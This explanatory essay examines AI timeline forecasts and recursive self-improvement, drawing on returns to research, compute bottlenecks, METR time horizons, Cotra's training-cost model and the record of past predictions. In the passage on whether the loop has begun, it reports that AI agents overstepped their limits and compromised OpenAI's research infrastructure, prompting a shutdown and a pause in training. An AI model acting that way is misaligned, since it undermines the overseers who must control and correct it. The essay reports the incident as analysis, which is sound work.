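A doubled pace does not by itself show that the loop will keep accelerating. Research speeds up partly because AI takes over a larger share of it, and that source of growth runs out once AI does all of it. After that, further acceleration depends on the returns to research effort.

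Economists express these returns as a number, r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that software twice as efficient lets those computers do twice as much research. If r is 1, the second doubling takes twice as much work as the first, but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. If r is above 1, the work grows more slowly than the workforce, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. (In the growth equation, r = 1 gives p = 1.)

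Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The table shows what those values imply if the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 34 months | 10.7 months | 7.3 months |
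| Third doubling | 96 months | 9.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 768 months | 7.6 months | 1.6 months |
| Time for all five | 98 years | 4 years | 2 years 4 months |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. Across the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible, those doublings take between a little over two years and most of a century. Their middle value is only slightly above 1, and a modest error would be enough to put it below 1. They thought it more likely than not that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

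The estimate is so uncertain because past data do little to narrow it down. Software improvement and research effort have both been fairly smooth, so many values of r fit the data about equally well. Computing power grew at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much the researchers contributed. And r, like p in the growth equation, may fall over time.

METR's result does not determine r either. During the year METR studied, AI took on a growing share of the work but people still did much of the rest, so the data do not show how fast AI systems would improve their successors without people. Some of the gain may have come from AI's growing share of the work, and that source of gain would end with full automation.

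### Experiments need computers

The calculation above also assumes that twice as much thinking produces twice as much research, even with the same computers. Many economists doubt this. If a useful experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, a company with 10,000 chips can run ten a week, however many AI researchers are proposing them. Better researchers can choose better experiments, but at some point the choice can't be improved any further.

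In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power. In their basic version, the two replace each other easily, so a self-improvement loop could run on a fixed stock of chips. In the other version, which accounts for the growing cost of experiments close to the size of the best models, researchers can hardly replace computing power at all, and extra AI researchers without extra chips would add very little.

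The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to be large. Davidson has argued that they often don't. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and clever researchers can learn more from small ones. This is a reasonable hope but risky to rely on. The agents that studied weak supervisors got results at a small scale that did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

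The evidence from inside the companies is weak so far. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show that better researchers can do without more chips.

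### Has the loop begun?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Three months earlier Anthropic had defined the term as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and had said "we are not there yet". Both statements can be true, because the loop that has clearly started at Anthropic still relies on people for part of the work. Naam's scepticism applies best to the claim that the loop had already changed the speed of the whole field, and nothing published by September refuted him.

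Some of Good's premises have more support now than they had in 1965. He assumed that an improved machine would also be a better designer. In the exercise with the training code, the speed-ups rose from about 3 to about 52 times within a year, which supports his assumption for one part of the job. Unlike EURISKO's skill at fighting space battles, much of the skill that makes a language model useful to customers, such as programming, is also useful for building the next one.

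No one has tested his premise that a machine's designs will surpass those of its makers across the whole task. Claude beats skilled people at speeding up a given program, but people still choose the goals. There were previously no estimates to test the premise that improvements will not shrink too quickly. Researchers have since produced some that support it and some that contradict it.

Delays have also mattered, though they are somewhat different from those suggested by Good's account of educating a machine like a child. Anthropic found that its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and that employees working with Claude produced far more ideas than the company could pursue. It has handed some of the reviewing to Claude, which may solve the problem or may only shift it to the people who must decide whether to trust Claude's reviews.

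Good worried that a machine might refuse to design its successor. Today's systems have shown no general reluctance to do AI research, but they have sometimes overstepped their limits while working. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful results, on its latest models intended for release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

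People can therefore interrupt the loop, a possibility that Good's argument left out and Chalmers's allowed for. OpenAI's figures suggest that partial interruptions have less effect than one might expect. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power going to models of that class fell by a further 59 per cent, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss.

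## How dates have been justified since 1976, and what past errors say about present forecasts

The founders mostly based their dates on how fast research seemed to be progressing. Later forecasters looked for measurable trends to extrapolate, starting with the speed of computers.

### Matching the brain

In 1976 Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, wrote an essay arguing that AI programs performed badly mainly because computers were much less powerful than brains. If so, a forecaster needs to know only how much computing a brain does and how fast computers are improving.

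Moravec's best-known calculation is in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second to do the retina's job. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so if it works about as efficiently, matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

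Personal computers reached 10⁹ instructions a second in about 1999. They then had to become 100,000 times faster, which is about 17 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, this takes 25 years and gives 2024, which fits Moravec's own forecast of the 2020s.

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $2,000 that does roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, but a computer with this card does not have human abilities. Moravec had also been far too early in 1978, when he thought that machines as capable as people might begin to appear in ten years if software kept pace.

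In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, yet at eighteen months per doubling it delays the date by only eleven and a half years. Extrapolating an exponential trend is attractive because even a huge error about the brain moves the date only modestly. Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029.

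Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call this type of argument "Moore's law hence AI", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress through a lot of ordinary work. People forecast grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to forecast an insight. A hardware-based date is sound only if grind is enough to produce AI, and forecasters often didn't argue that it was. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight with no predictable date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and a mathematician reportedly found in November 2026.

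The history of neural networks gives Moravec some support, since the basic method of training them was familiar by the 1980s but produced impressive results only with far more computing power. However, he estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. Training a leading model of 2023 took roughly 10²⁵ operations, which would take that graphics card more than 3,000 years.

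### The cost of training

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared several estimates of how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

A low estimate is based on the computation a human brain does while growing up. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to 10²⁴ over the first billion seconds of life (about 32 years). A very high estimate, about 10⁴¹, includes everything nervous systems computed during evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. These depend heavily on how long the network has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, but a network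 learning to run a company might have to work for months before its results can be judged.

She then estimated when somebody could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Cotra's estimates ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations. If affordable computing grows tenfold every three years, including gains from better algorithms, it would take 51 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest. By 2023 companies had trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations and no new Industrial Revolution had followed, which counts against the lowest estimate, though Cotra had given it a weight of only 5 per cent. The model could not settle the date, but it let critics see which assumption they disputed and by how many years it shifted the forecast.

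### The length of tasks

A forecaster who relies on chips and training budgets still has to guess what they will produce, whereas METR measures the results. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people with relevant skills to do each task, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each system, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean two hours of unattended work.

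Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. Measured only from 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

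The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which would take 3.8 more doublings. AI systems would reach that length in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, in May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days.

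The starting point is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set contained few long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

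Outsiders have checked the trend and found it more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the early part of the trend may make progress look faster than it was.

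The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* argued that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then decided the best models' scores, and that AI companies train for these kinds of task. METR says that its human completion times resemble those of a new hire, who knows less about a project than its regular staff, and that horizons probably differ by several powers of ten between kinds of work. An eight-hour horizon on these tasks therefore does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any given job.

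METR released a new set of tests on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

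Even a perfect measurement would not give a date, because forecasters must still decide how long a horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used METR's trend to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admits that it is unclear what horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of work to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. The forecast still depends partly on an impression of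 progress, though less than the predictions of AI's founders did.

### Ninety-five old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also carried out the first large study of how such forecasts had performed. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the middle of any range. Thirty-four of the 95 dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which supports the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away.

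Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

The finding that people quoted most was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. It was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, appeared as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong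 sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Others | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |

The groups are small, but they look very different. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon.

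The further claim that failed predictions resemble the rest has a different problem. A forecast can fail only after its date has passed, so a list of failures leaves out most of the long-range forecasts from recent decades. Fifteen predictions selected this way can't show that the others share their errors.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection without duplicates, survey averages or statements about something other than general AI, which reduced the 95 predictions to 65. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All six gave less than the typical 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time. The founders volunteered nearly all of their famous dates, and AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a date in public name one about ten years earlier than similar people do in surveys.

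Muehlhauser thought the collection too narrow to support strong conclusions. He sorted the 65 forecasts into the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s (18), people interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012 (23), and others (29). The 29 is probably a misprint for 19, because the figures add up to 75 and Muehlhauser says the named groups make up about 70 per cent of the collection (46 out of 65 is 71 per cent). Either figure is consistent with his conclusion. He found only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on extrapolations of computing power. The collection is therefore almost no evidence of what most researchers expected in those years.

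### Do the old failures count against today's forecasts?

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed has failed. The same is true of any invention that has not yet been made, including one that will arrive soon, so these failures alone do not show that human-level AI is far off.

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson worked out how much a record of failure should matter. Suppose a cautious person in 1956 gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year of research. Under Davidson's rule, each failed year adds one to the 300, so after 70 years the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. An optimist who started at 1 in 2 would now be at 1 in 72. The failed years greatly reduce the optimist's estimate but barely change the cautious person's. The calculation ignores everything known about how far the research has got, which is what people now disagree about.

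Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then computer scientists at Princeton, made a better case for discounting present forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe the history of AI as a ladder on which each rung, such as programmable computers or machine learning, makes it easier to get a computer to do a new task. Few rungs seemed to remain at the time of Dartmouth, and now people say that only larger models or better agents are missing. But someone on the ladder cannot see how many rungs remain. They rightly treat past failures as evidence of a specific mistake that forecasters could be making again.

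Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rearranged the buildings to suit the motors. This is a strong reason not to expect AI to transform the whole economy within a few years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, because the companies that build the systems are also their keenest users and can adopt them immediately.

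Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google already contradict the extrapolations. The OpenAI figures come from a report on its own research tasks. The company estimated that, from March to October 2026, the share agents finished by themselves rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

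Drawing METR's kind of curve through those two points puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured in the spring, though part of the gap comes from METR timing people who were new to the work. The growth rate, one doubling every five months, fits the extrapolations better. But the 80 per cent horizon on the same curves hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. Two points per curve is very little data, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside its range. Still, they agree with Naam's observation that reliable work has improved much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

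People who reject the discount reply that the founders had no such curves to argue about. Today's forecasters have hundreds of scored tasks and can make forecasts that are testable within a year.

### Forecasts that have come due

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about what AI would do during 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were much more optimistic than the general public. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with the survey's organizers and the AI Futures Project:

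| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; skilled people score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| OSWorld (using ordinary programs) | 60 per cent | 72.6 per cent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent |
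| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2 per cent | About 0.6 per cent |

This is a respectable record. The FrontierMath score was 2 per cent when the survey opened and 24 per cent after OpenAI announced a new model, and the median forecast was less than one point from the eventual score. The largest errors on tests and money were underestimates of progress. The forecasters expected too much on only one test, SWE-bench Verified, which later turned out to be faulty. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found flawed tests for at least 82 of the 500 problems, which would limit a model that solved all the others to about 84 per cent.

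The forecasting record is weaker evidence about AGI than it seems. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made no more accurate forecasts than those who expected them later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will replace researchers, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, is a stricter test, because it described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July when more data came in. They were grading their own work and had to choose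 how to average very different quantities, but they still concluded that they had predicted progress that was too fast.

Other forecasts were much too slow. In 2021 forecasters recruited by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI system would score about 13 per cent on a set of school competition problems by mid-2022. The best system scored 50 per cent. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought this much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's forecast was also too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that in August even the most aggressive version of the project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They later calculated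 a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's study of Anthropic.

Not all recent errors follow this pattern. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still needed radiologists ten years later.

Recent forecasts of test scores have been about right or too slow, so discounting every forecast for optimism would have made many of them worse. Hinton's mistake was closer to the founders', because he inferred from AI's success at one task that it would replace the people who do that task. Forecasts of AGI still require that kind of inference, and nobody yet has a good record of getting it right.

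### The dates in late 2026

Forecasters now give dates from 2027 to the next century, partly because they are forecasting different things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the team's 2022 survey. For the full automation of every occupation, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion.

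In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, about a system better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If so, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. Combining the experts' answers gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

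Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a few tests of conversation, school knowledge and game-playing, and for a full one, which also has to assemble a complicated model car. The AI Futures Project forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human ones working without AI. The table sets these forecasts beside the answers that Michie published:

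| Forecast | Target | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's respondents, 1972 | Intelligence at the adult human level | 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent 20 to 50, 42 per cent more than 50 | 20 to 50 (median) |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task, if nothing disrupts science | Even chance by 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation, if nothing disrupts science | Even chance by 2116 | 93 |
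| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Non-physical occupations, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 (median) | 24 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Full general system, with robotics | October 2032 | 6 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general system | August 2028 | 2 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | 1½ |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | Likely during 2027 | About 1 |

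The broad surveys put human-level machines about as far away as many computer scientists did in 1972. That doesn't show that experts have learned nothing, because the modern definitions are more demanding and the AI Impacts survey is three years old. But the claim that experts now expect AGI within a few years describes only a particular group of them. The shortest dates come from people who study the trends full time or work at AI companies, and who volunteer their forecasts. AI Impacts found that volunteers named earlier dates in the past too.

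The AI Futures Project's forecast has also changed a lot. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by 10 November he and all his co-authors thought one was likely to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

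They supported the change with several calculations. Extrapolating Anthropic's ratings of the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027, and extrapolating its employees' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the versions that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times. It would no longer support such an early date if the speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because so many of them use figures from a single company.

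In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepted the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. He worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought the METR study should not have surprised anyone who had listened to the companies.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already changed his forecast for full recursive self-improvement. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he now thinks it is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. One of his reasons was TasteVal, a test of how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts on the test's eight tasks at about a thirtieth of their cost. But TasteVal does not require AI systems to choose which problem to study,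 and METR's failed attempt to get AI systems to produce useful new tests suggests that this is still a weakness.

The AI Futures forecast is conditional on AI companies not slowing down, and that condition may matter as much as the date. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want the companies to pause or slow down, and OpenAI has already paused some of its training this year. If the companies do slow down and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will not have failed, because its condition was not met. It will then be very hard to tell whether the forecast would otherwise have come true.
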